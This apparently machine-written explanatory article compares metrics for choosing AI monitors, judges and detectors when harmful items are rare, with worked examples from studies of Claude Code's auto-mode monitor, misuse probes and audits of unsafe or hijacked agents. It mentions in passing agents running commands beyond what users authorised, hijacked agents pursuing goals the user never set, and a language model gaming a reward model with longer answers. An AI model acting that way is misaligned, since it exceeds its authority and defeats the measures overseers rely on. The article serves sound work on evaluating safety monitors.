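# Base rates and the choice of metric for comparing AI monitors, judges and detectors

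## Detectors, base rates and the scores in common use

A detector is a system that labels items as harmful or harmless. AI developers run detectors over the requests people send to a model, its answers, and the actions it takes as an agent, because there is too much for people to read. Most of these detectors are themselves AI models, and they can miss harmful items or raise false alarms over harmless ones. A developer comparing two detectors often finds that one misses fewer harmful items while the other raises fewer false alarms, and needs a score to choose between them. Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders. This problem is worst when the base rate, or prevalence (the share of items that are truly harmful), is low.

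### What the detectors do

A monitor reads what an AI system does, either while it works or afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has one. The agent runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission first, but users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stopped paying close attention to what they approved. In auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides in the user's place whether to block a command. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, first answers yes or no. The model reasons about the command at length and decides again only if the filter flags it.

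Anthropic measured the filter alone and then the two stages together, on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real commands that went beyond what the user had authorised. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous commands. With the second stage added, the figures were 0.4% and 17%. So the longer check removes about 95% of the false alarms and lets through more than twice as many dangerous commands. Anthropic chose the two-stage version. (The 17% is about nine commands out of 52, so a few cases either way would move it a good deal.)

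People who approve commands are detectors too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one plainly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 143 of these commands (14%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). These figures leave out false alarms, so a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%.

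A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its next word. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. Probes are attractive because they add very little to the cost of running the main model, which computes its activations anyway. A second language model that reads everything could double that cost. A probe outputs a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm.

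Kramár and colleagues compared probes with language models given a detection prompt, and no detector did best on every kind of input. Their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.58% of short attack requests. On hard negatives, harmless security questions that closely resemble attacks, the probe raised false alarms 6.71% of the time and Flash 14.09%. But the probe missed 26.25% of attacks that emerged over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 13.51%.

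Choosing between detectors looks easier when developers hold one kind of error fixed. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that a detector flagged at most 5% of benign validation traces. Their probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The probe was clearly better at that setting, but alarms on 5% of harmless work may be too many for anyone to tolerate.

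A judge grades a model's responses, and often the total matters more than any single verdict. Developers run a new model on a set of prompts, have the judge mark each response, and calculate how often the model broke a rule. To choose the judge, they need a golden set, a collection of responses with trusted labels. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes such a choice at Meta, on a golden set of 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke the safety rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the acceptable responses, while the other caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 8%. The chosen judge's verdicts inform decisions about releasing models.

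A reward model, a slightly unusual member of this family, gives an answer a single score for quality, and training then pushes a language model towards answers with high scores. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared over 100 reward models, mostly by how often they picked the one right answer out of four, where guessing scores 25%. The choice of reward model affects training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that a language model trained against the smallest tended to raise its score by writing longer answers.

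### Four outcomes and the scores that use them

Once a detector gives a yes or a no, each item falls into one of four cells.

| | Detector flags the item | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Item is harmful | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| Item is harmless | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

All the scores are computed from these four counts. The definitions below use N for the total number of items and π for the base rate.

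| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π | (TP + FN) / N | share of all items that are harmful |
| True-positive rate, TPR (recall, sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful items that the detector flags |
| False-positive rate, FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless items that the detector flags |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) = 1 − FPR | share of harmless items that it leaves alone |
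| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged items that are harmful |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | share of all items that it labels correctly |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and TPR |
| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | catch rate minus false-alarm rate |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + specificity) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2 | average of the success rates on the two classes |
| G-mean | √(TPR × specificity) | geometric mean of the same two rates |

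The most important difference between these scores is which rows of the four-cell table they use. TPR uses only the harmful row and FPR only the harmless row. If a tester adds ten thousand more harmless items of the same sort to the test, TPR does not change, and FPR changes only by chance. J, balanced accuracy and the g-mean combine only TPR and FPR, so they do not depend on the base rate either. Precision, accuracy and F1 mix counts from both rows, so they change with the proportion of harmful items in the test set even if the detector stays the same. F1 also leaves out true negatives, which Collot and colleagues count as a fatal flaw in a metric for choosing judges.

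Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, trace J, also called informedness, to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, warned that a system with lower J can score better on recall, precision, F1 or accuracy.

The four counts can also be rebuilt from the rates. As Chicco and colleagues set out, and Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, derive again for chemistry, N, π, TPR and FPR fix the whole table:

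TP = N × π × TPR  
FN = N × π × (1 − TPR)  
FP = N × (1 − π) × FPR  
TN = N × (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

This lets a developer measure TPR and FPR on one set of items and then work out the counts for a different base rate, provided that both rates stay the same. The base rate of a test set is often accidental. Chicco and colleagues give the example of medical studies, where it depends on how many healthy controls the researchers happened to recruit.

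Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold, which sets the balance between misses and false alarms. Each threshold gives one pair (FPR, TPR), called the operating point. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots all of these points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. It runs from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. A detector that flags items at random lies on the diagonal between these corners, so any useful detector lies above it. J is the vertical distance from the operating point down to the diagonal. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against TPR.

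### Two monitors on a test and in use

Suppose a developer has two monitors for an agent's actions. Monitor A catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 10% of harmless ones (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.10). Monitor B catches 60% of harmful actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.001). The arithmetic is the same whether they are different systems or one system at two thresholds.

The developer first tries the two monitors on a balanced test of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions. Monitor A classifies 900 of each correctly. Monitor B catches 600 of the harmful actions and raises one false alarm. The developer then works out how the same monitors would perform over a million actions in use, of which 1,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%.

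| | A, balanced test | B, balanced test | A, million actions | B, million actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 900 | 600 | 900 | 600 |
| Misses | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 100 | 1 | 99,900 | 999 |
| True negatives | 900 | 999 | 899,100 | 998,001 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 79.95% | 90% | 99.86% |
| Precision | 90% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.018 | 0.46 |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.599 | 0.80 | 0.599 |
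| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| G-mean | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Monitor A scores higher than monitor B on accuracy and F1 in the test, but lower on both in use. In both settings, A scores higher on J, balanced accuracy and the g-mean, and B scores higher on precision.

Accuracy is an especially weak metric at this base rate. A monitor that never fires gets all 999,000 harmless actions right, so it is 99.9% accurate, which beats Monitor B's 99.86%. Accuracy equals π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR). With π at 0.001, catching every harmful action rather than none adds only a tenth of a percentage point, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

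Whether Monitor B is better than Monitor A depends on what happens after an alarm. Someone who investigates all of A's alarms reads 112 for each harmful action found, against fewer than three for B, but also finds 300 harmful actions that B misses. If each alarm wakes an engineer, A is unusable. If an alarm only sends the action to a second, more careful model, 100,800 alarms may be acceptable, and this is roughly how the fast filter in Claude Code is used.

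### Bayes' rule for alarms

The collapse in A's precision, from 90% to 0.9%, follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm:

P(harmful | alarm) = P(alarm | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(alarm)

The left-hand side is precision, P(alarm | harmful) is TPR and P(harmful) is π. Alarms come from two places, harmful items that the detector catches and harmless items that it flags by mistake, so P(alarm) = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR. Hence

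precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For Monitor A at a base rate of 0.001 this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999), or 0.9%.

The same rule is easier to use in odds. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of harm before the alarm, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the ratio TPR / FPR. That ratio is 9 for Monitor A and 600 for Monitor B. The odds are 1 to 999 before any alarm, 9 to 999 after an alarm from A, and 600 to 999 after an alarm from B. When harm is rare, more than half of the alarms can be real only if FPR is smaller than about π × TPR. Improving TPR is not enough on its own, because TPR cannot exceed 1, while FPR can keep falling by factors of ten.

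People often overlook the base rate and treat a test's accuracy as the chance that a positive result is true, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how police scanned about 170,000 faces for persons of interest at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. The software flagged 2,470 people, of whom 2,297 were false matches. Only about 1.4% of the faces produced a false alarm, but precision was 7%. The catch rate can't be calculated from counts of alarms, because it also depends on how many wanted people walked past the cameras without a match.

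### The worry in computer security

The problem arose earlier in computer security, with intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. In 2000, Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than its ability to recognise an attack does.

The argument rests on an imaginary but modest installation: a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who probably has other duties. Its computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two attempted intrusions happen daily, and each leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so π is 2 in 100,000. From there Axelsson applied Bayes' rule:

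| Detection rate (TPR) | False-alarm rate (FPR) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Losing three tenths of the detections lowers precision by eight percentage points, but letting the false-alarm rate rise a hundredfold makes the system useless even with perfect detection. Monitor B, whose FPR of 0.001 looked strict above, would have a precision of about 1.2% in this installation.

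The bottom row of the table amounts to about 100 false alarms a day, which an officer might just have time to check. Axelsson thought the officer would stop checking anyway, because the alarms would nearly always be wrong. This claim has weaker support than the arithmetic. Nobody had tested it in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which seemed to show that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. He then compared published test results with his requirement. A few detectors came close to it, but several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, including all the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual. He advised measuring false alarms against the number of intrusions expected, rather than against the number of harmless events.

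Later work took the low base rate as given and studied how to respond to alarms. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the system pointless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them.

Axelsson's case was weakest on the base rate, which he acknowledged was an assumption. He called for measurements to replace it. He also pointed out the difficulty of choosing a unit of counting. Rates per record, per event and per user differ, and the choice among them changes both π and FPR. AI monitors have the same difficulty, because a developer can count single actions, passages of text or whole sessions. If Monitor B's errors were independent, its one false alarm per thousand harmless actions would mean at least one false alarm in about 39% of harmless sessions of 500 actions each.

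## When two scores rank the same detectors in opposite order

Monitors A and B swapped places on accuracy and F1 between the balanced test and use, although neither monitor had changed. A's precision fell sharply, but B had the higher precision in both settings, so their order on precision stayed the same. Saying that a score "depends on the base rate" can therefore mean that one detector's value changes or that the order of two detectors changes. A developer who has to pick one detector needs to know whether the order changes, and large changes in the values don't always change the order.

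| Score | Can one detector's value change with the base rate? | Can the order of two detectors change? |
|---|---|---|
| J, balanced accuracy, g-mean | no | no |
| Precision | yes | no |
| Accuracy, F1 | yes | yes |

Guides to metrics often cover only the middle column. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) sorts 22 scores by whether they change when only the base rate changes, and half of them do.

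The table holds when the developer keeps the same thresholds and each detector has the same TPR and FPR at every base rate.

### Scores whose order never changes

J, balanced accuracy and the g-mean do not depend on π, so changing π cannot change how any of them ranks detectors. Balanced accuracy always ranks detectors in the same order as J, but the g-mean can rank them differently. A detector that catches 50% of harmful items and raises no false alarms has a J of 0.50 and a g-mean of 0.71. One that catches 72% of harmful items and flags 25% of harmless ones has a lower J, 0.47, but a higher g-mean, 0.73.

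For precision, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives the proof:

odds that an alarm is real = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

Two detectors that watch the same stream share the factor π / (1 − π), so their precision can differ only through TPR / FPR. The detector with the larger ratio has the higher precision at any fixed base rate between 0 and 100%, so the two scores rank detectors in the same order. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) proves the equivalent statement that precision always falls as FPR / TPR rises. *The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general theory of such orderings, in which an increasing function of a score ranks detectors exactly as the score does.

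The ratio is 9 for Monitor A and 600 for Monitor B, so precision ranks B first at every base rate, including 50%, whereas J always ranks A first. The disagreement matters more when the base rate is low. On a balanced test, choosing A means a precision of 90% instead of 99.8%, a difference a developer might well accept. At a base rate of 0.1%, it means 0.9% instead of 37.5%.

This proof covers a single operating point, but AUPRC averages precision over many thresholds. Brabec and colleagues show that two detectors can switch order on AUPRC as the base rate changes.

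### Where accuracy changes its order

Let ΔTPR be the TPR of A minus that of B, and ΔFPR the FPR of A minus that of B. From the formula for accuracy in the previous section,

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = π × ΔTPR − (1 − π) × ΔFPR

The two accuracies are equal when

π / (1 − π) = ΔFPR / ΔTPR

For the two monitors, the right-hand side is 0.099 / 0.30 = 0.33, which gives a base rate of 24.8%. Monitor A is more accurate above that rate, and Monitor B is more accurate below it. Whenever one detector has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR than another, their accuracy ranking reverses at some base rate between 0 and 100%.

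Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, draw the same condition on the ROC plot. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, detectors of equal accuracy lie on a straight line with slope (1 − π) / π, and higher lines are better. At a base rate of 50% the slope is 1, and accuracy and J rank detectors in the same order. At 0.1% the slope is 999, so the line is almost vertical, and one extra percentage point of false alarms outweighs any possible gain in catch rate.

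The order of two monitors by accuracy can change with the base rate even if one monitor's accuracy stays constant. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), accuracy rises with the base rate if TPR exceeds specificity, falls if TPR is below specificity, and stays constant if they are equal. Monitor A has a TPR and a specificity of 0.90, so it is 90% accurate at every base rate. Monitor B classifies harmless actions more accurately than harmful ones, so its accuracy rises as harm becomes rarer and eventually exceeds A's.

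The formula also gives the base rate below which a detector is less accurate than a monitor that never fires. Such a monitor has a TPR and an FPR of zero, so the two are equally accurate when π / (1 − π) = FPR / TPR. At that base rate, exactly half of the detector's alarms are real, so the detector is more accurate only if its precision is above 50%. Monitor A exceeds 50% precision when the base rate is above 10%, and Monitor B when it is above 0.17%.

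### Where F1 changes its order

Write k for (1 − π) / π, the number of harmless items per harmful item. Powers gives F1 in terms of the rates and this ratio:

F1 = 2 × TPR / (TPR + k × FPR + 1)

Dividing top and bottom by TPR turns this into

F1 = 2 / (1 + (1 + k × FPR) / TPR)

The detector with the smaller value of (1 + k × FPR) / TPR therefore has the higher F1. The term k × FPR is the number of false alarms per harmful item in the stream.

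For Monitor A the expression is (1 + 0.1k) / 0.9, and for Monitor B it is (1 + 0.001k) / 0.6. They are equal at k = 5.08, a base rate of 16.5%. For any pair in which A has the higher TPR, the crossover is at

k = ΔTPR / (TPR of B × FPR of A − TPR of A × FPR of B)

The denominator is positive only if B has the higher precision. If A has both the higher precision and the higher TPR, it has the higher F1 at every base rate, so there is no crossover.

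The next table applies these formulas to the two monitors. Each cell shows A and then B, with the higher score in bold.

| Score | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% | π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **90%** / 80% | 90% / **95.9%** | 90% / **99.5%** | 90% / **99.86%** |
| F1 | **0.90** / 0.75 | 0.64 / **0.75** | 0.15 / **0.71** | 0.02 / **0.46** |
| Precision | 90% / **99.8%** | 50% / **98.5%** | 8.3% / **85.8%** | 0.9% / **37.5%** |
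| Youden's J | **0.80** / 0.60 | **0.80** / 0.60 | **0.80** / 0.60 | **0.80** / 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | **0.90** / 0.80 | **0.90** / 0.80 | **0.90** / 0.80 | **0.90** / 0.80 |
| G-mean | **0.90** / 0.77 | **0.90** / 0.77 | **0.90** / 0.77 | **0.90** / 0.77 |

The rankings by accuracy and by F1 both reverse between the base rates in the first two columns, but at different points. At a base rate of 20%, for instance, B has higher accuracy but A has higher F1.

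At base rates of 10% and below, F1 gives the same order as precision. F1 ranks detectors by the sum of 1 / TPR and k × FPR / TPR. As π approaches 0, k grows without limit, so the order depends on FPR / TPR, the same ratio that determines the precision ranking. As π approaches 100%, k approaches 0 and F1 ranks by TPR alone. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) prove this geometrically in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*. On the ROC plot, detectors with equal F1 lie on a line through the point (−π / (1 − π), 0), while detectors with equal precision lie on a line through the origin. As π falls, the F1 point moves towards the origin and the F1 ranking approaches the precision ranking.

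The straight line through the operating points of B and A gives both crossovers. Its slope is 3.03, which is the value of k where their accuracies are equal. Extended to the left, the line meets the horizontal axis at −0.197, and their F1 scores are equal when π / (1 − π) is 0.197.

The base rate below which F1 ranks two detectors in the same order as precision depends on the detectors. For Monitors A and B, the F1 order switches to match precision when A raises about one false alarm for every two harmful items. Other pairs switch at far lower base rates. Suppose one detector has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.002%, while another has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.001%. At a base rate of 0.1%, both raise so few false alarms that TPR still decides the F1 order, so the first detector ranks higher. It ranks slightly lower on precision, at 97.8% compared with 98.4%. F1 gives the same order as precision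 only below a base rate of about 0.001%.

Rankings by F1 or accuracy can change with the base rate, so whoever assembles the test set may decide which monitor ranks higher without meaning to. Monitor A has the higher F1 when 50% of the actions in the set are harmful, but Monitor B does when 10% are. Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could also do this on purpose, by picking the base rate that favors their own classifier. They recommend plotting F1 against the base rate instead of reporting a single number. Such disagreements between metrics also occur in practice. Collot and colleagues report that F1 and J ranked the two judges at Meta in opposite order.

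### Full and gated audits of an agent's actions

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) contains a real pair of detectors that two scores rank in opposite order. It compares two ways of having a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, audit an agent. In the full audit, the model examines every action. In the gated audit, rules that take little compute screen the actions first, and the model examines only those that trigger a rule. A rule might fire, for example, when an agent that has read sensitive data is about to send something out. Both versions flag a run if the model returns one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious".

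Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs by four older models on OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of 356 workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. A program labelled each run by inspecting the final state of the system, and GPT-4.1 labelled it by reading the whole run. They kept the 303 runs on which the two labels agreed, which makes the labels more trustworthy but probably also removes the hardest cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 80 of these runs to refine the gate's rules and the audit instructions, and another 74 were used for validation. The test set held the remaining 149 runs (81 unsafe and 68 safe), which came from tasks not used in tuning.

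| | Full audit | Gated audit |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 81.5% (66 of 81) | 72.8% (59 of 81) |
| FPR | 11.8% (8 of 68) | 5.9% (4 of 68) |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy on the test set | 84.6% | 82.6% |
| F1 on the test set | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Precision on the test set | 89.2% | 93.7% |
| Precision at a base rate of 1% | 6.5% | 11.1% |

Zhang and colleagues report the rates and the tokens. The other rows, and the crossover points below, are calculated from those rates. On the test set, where 54% of runs are unsafe, the full audit scores higher on J, accuracy and F1, and the gated audit scores higher on precision. The gated audit would overtake the full audit on accuracy if the share of unsafe runs fell below about 40%, and on F1 if it fell below about 30%. At that point the gated audit would lead on accuracy, F1 and precision, and the full audit would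 still lead on J.

Zhang and colleagues say that fewer false alarms are especially valuable where harmless runs dominate, if the lower TPR is acceptable. But they tuned the gate on TPR − FPR (which is J) minus a penalty for tokens, an objective that does not include the base rate. With their penalty weight of 0.1 and the untuned gate's 34,000 tokens per run as the baseline, the gated audit scores about 0.63 on the test set and the full audit about 0.56, because the gated audit uses fewer tokens.

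These comparisons rest on few runs. The order on J would reverse if the full audit raised two more false alarms. Baygin and colleagues recommend comparing two detectors on the same test set with McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which they disagree. The full audit alone caught ten of the unsafe runs, and the totals imply that the gated audit alone caught three. If the two had equal catch rates, a split at least this uneven would still arise about 9% of the time. The evidence for a difference in false alarms is no stronger. Even if all four of the gated audit's false alarms were among the full audit's eight, the corresponding figure would be 12.5%. Several runs share a task, so the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest.

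The precision ranking is harder to reverse, since the gated audit would have to raise four more false alarms to lose its lead. The 74 validation runs suggest that this could happen. The tuned gate flagged 8 of the 33 safe runs there (24%), compared with 6% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to safe runs that repeatedly drew "suspicious" verdicts. They report no full-audit result for the validation runs, so readers can't tell which audit would have ranked first there.

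The model sometimes refused an audit request because the agent's actions contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Of the gated audit's 59 detections, 14 depend on a refusal alone. Without refusals, the TPRs would be at least 64.2% for the full audit and 55.6% for the gated one, and the FPRs at least 8.8% and 4.4%. J and precision still rank the two audits in opposite order at those figures, but the figures are only lower bounds because each audit stopped at the refusal.

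Small samples are a particular problem for precision because it depends so heavily on FPR. Brabec and colleagues point out that even 10,000 harmless test items yield only about ten false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%, so a few more or fewer change the estimate considerably. Monitor B's FPR came from a single false alarm among 1,000 harmless actions, which gives a 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for a proportion) of about 0.02% to 0.56%. At a base rate of 0.1%, B's precision could then be anywhere from 10% to 77%. B would still rank above A, whose precision is 0.9%, but a developer would struggle to plan a review team with a range that wide.

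### One monitor at two thresholds

Two scores can disagree about which of two thresholds is better, just as they can about two systems. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user never set. The monitor ran with Llama 3.3 70B on 831 synthetic traces of hijacked agents and 825 others, of which 225 were hard negatives.

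The monitor's released rule flags a trace if the model objects to any step. It caught 84.7% of hijacked traces and flagged 22.1% of the others. Abbasi and colleagues also tried a threshold on the model's confidence, set to catch 80% of the attacks in separate training data. The threshold caught 76.9% of hijacked traces and flagged 17.3% of the others. The released rule has the higher J (0.63 against 0.60), but at a base rate of 2% the threshold has the higher precision (8.3% against 7.3%). By the formulas above, the threshold also has the higher accuracy at base rates below about 38% and the higher F1 below about 23%.

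The disagreement hardly matters here, because the uncertainty ranges that Abbasi and colleagues give for the two precisions overlap, and more than nine in ten alarms would be false with either setting. The difference is larger with another detector, a small neural network that they trained to read the sequence of an agent's tool calls. It caught 68.2% of hijacked traces and flagged 4.5% of the other traces, which gives a precision of 23.8% at the same base rate.

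That network also has a slightly higher J than the released rule, 0.637 against 0.626, although it catches fewer attacks. So J and precision can agree even when each detector is better on one kind of error. They disagree only when the detector with the higher TPR gains more TPR than it adds FPR but has the lower ratio of TPR to FPR. The released rule fails the first condition because it gains 16.5 percentage points of TPR over the network but adds 17.6 points of FPR.

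### When every score gives the same order

If one detector has both a higher TPR and a lower FPR than another, every score in the tables above ranks it higher at every base rate, because each score rises with TPR and falls as FPR increases. On the ROC plot, its operating point lies up and to the left of the other's, which Provost and Fawcett call "northwest".

The study of audits has two such cases. Before tuning, the gated audit had a TPR of 37.0% and an FPR of 13.2%, which is worse on both counts than either audit in the table. The other case depends on the rule for flagging a run. Zhang and colleagues recalculated their results with three verdicts of "suspicious" no longer enough to flag a run. The gated audit then had a TPR of 63.0% and an FPR of 4.4%, and the full audit 61.7% and 7.4%. With this one change the disagreement between the scores disappears and the gated audit wins on everything.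 (The margin is one unsafe run and two safe ones.)

F1 has a weaker requirement. Piérard and colleagues show that if precision and TPR rank two detectors in the same order, F1 does too. They also measured how often precision and TPR agree in one field with public leaderboards, separating moving objects from the background in video. Across 53 videos, with about 60 methods on each, the two scores gave the same order for 62% of pairs on average. For the other 38%, the choice of score could change which method ranked higher.

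With three or more detectors, a developer can sometimes discard one without knowing the base rate, even if no single rival beats it on both TPR and FPR. Suppose Monitor C catches 70% of harmful actions and flags 5% of harmless ones. Monitor A has a worse FPR and Monitor B a worse TPR. But if the developer randomly sends about half of all actions to A and the rest to B, the combination also flags 5% of harmless actions and catches 75% of harmful ones. C therefore lies below the straight line between A and B on the ROC plot. Provost and Fawcett show that such a detector is never the best choice on accuracy or expected cost, whatever the base rate. The same holds for J, precision and F1, because they also rank detectors by straight lines on the plot.

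## The case for scores that ignore the base rate: balanced accuracy, Youden's J and the g-mean

Collot and colleagues see J's indifference to the base rate, which balanced accuracy and the g-mean share, as the main reason to use it. A developer who expects harmful actions to be rare may consider this a defect. But Collot and colleagues study judges that developers use to compare models' violation rates, and for this purpose J has a supporting derivation that accuracy and F1 lack.

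### J as the slope of the measured rate

Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share x of its responses. The judge flags a share TPR of those violations and a share FPR of all other responses, so the measured violation rate is

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x

This is a straight line with slope J. If two models' true rates differ by Δx, FPR cancels and the measured difference is

Δy = J × Δx

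If one model never broke the rules and another broke them in 10% of its responses, the stricter of the two judges at Meta (the one that flags more responses, with a J of 0.61) would give them violation rates of 14.5% and 20.6%. The lenient judge, with a J of 0.49, would give 7.5% and 12.4%. Both judges would overstate both rates, but the stricter one would preserve 6.1 points of the 10-point gap between the models, compared with 4.9 for the lenient one.

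The slope is the same whatever the models' true violation rates are. But a judge's F1 or accuracy depends on the share of violations in the golden set, which may be unlike the violation rate of any model being compared.

Collot and colleagues set three criteria for a score used to choose judges:

- It should not change with the share of violations in the golden set.
- It should not depend on which class the developer calls positive.
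- It should reflect performance on both classes, because misses and false alarms both distort a measured rate.

J and balanced accuracy meet all three. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy because people are used to a scale from 0 to 1.

Their two worked cases each compare a stricter judge with a more lenient one. One is the safety case already described, where 8.3% of examples are positive. The other tests whether responses follow a required format, and 20% of its 1,000 golden examples are positive. The F1 scores below follow from the published counts, and the higher score in each pair is in bold.

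| | Safety, stricter | Safety, lenient | Format, stricter | Format, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 76% | 57% | 25% | 20% |
| FPR | 14.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Youden's J | **0.61** | 0.49 | **0.225** | 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | **0.81** | 0.75 | **0.61** | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | **0.90** | 0.83 | **0.84** |
| F1 | 0.45 | **0.47** | **0.37** | 0.33 |

The format case also illustrates the second criterion. In the table, the stricter judge has the higher F1. If the developer swaps the labels so that the other 80% of responses count as positive, the lenient judge has the higher F1, 0.91 compared with 0.90, even though neither judge has changed a verdict.

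Collot and colleagues say balanced accuracy "correctly" identifies the better judge in both cases. But neither case includes an independent check of which judge compares models better, so their verdict is based on J itself. The format case is also very close. The stricter judge caught ten more of the 200 positives, which could easily be chance.

### The simulation

Collot and colleagues' simulation includes an independent check. In each of 100,000 scenarios, they gave five simulated models violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three simulated judges a random TPR and FPR. Each judge graded a sample of every model's responses, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then scored the judges on a simulated golden set and recorded how often each score picked the best judge.

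| Score used to choose the judge | Best judge chosen |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% |
| Macro-F1 (the average of F1 for the two classes) | 70.7% |
| Accuracy | 67.5% |
| F1 | 61.7% |

On average, the judge chosen by balanced accuracy ordered 3.3 percentage points fewer pairs correctly than the best judge, while the judge chosen by accuracy ordered 6.7 points fewer.

For these results, the main text gives sample sizes of 200 responses per model and 800 golden examples, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each. The discrepancy probably matters little, because Collot and colleagues also varied both sizes from 25 to 51,000 and balanced accuracy came first throughout. When they made positives very rare in the golden set (0.5% to 5%), the loss from using accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from using balanced accuracy rose only slightly.

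If a developer wants to compare models that break rules fairly often, and the golden set has an arbitrary mix of examples, balanced accuracy is a better guide than accuracy or F1.

### Sampling noise at low violation rates

A steeper slope helps only if the measured gap is large compared with chance variation. When a judge grades n responses from a model, the measured rate has a standard error of √(y × (1 − y) / n). For two models with similar rates, the number of standard errors between them is therefore proportional to

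J / √(y × (1 − y))

Collot and colleagues' derivation covers only the numerator of this ratio. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the square of the ratio, which is the information each judged response gives about the true rate when the judge's error rates are known.

The denominator matters a lot for Monitors A and B. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a model that takes harmful actions 0.1% of the time from one that does so 0.2% of the time, with an expected gap of two standard errors. The sample sizes below are calculated from the standard error formula, not taken from a published result.

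| Detector | Youden's J | Measured rates for the two models | Actions needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.80 | 10.08% and 10.16% | about 1.1 million |
| Monitor B | 0.599 | 0.16% and 0.22% | about 42,000 |
| A detector with no errors | 1 | 0.1% and 0.2% | about 12,000 |

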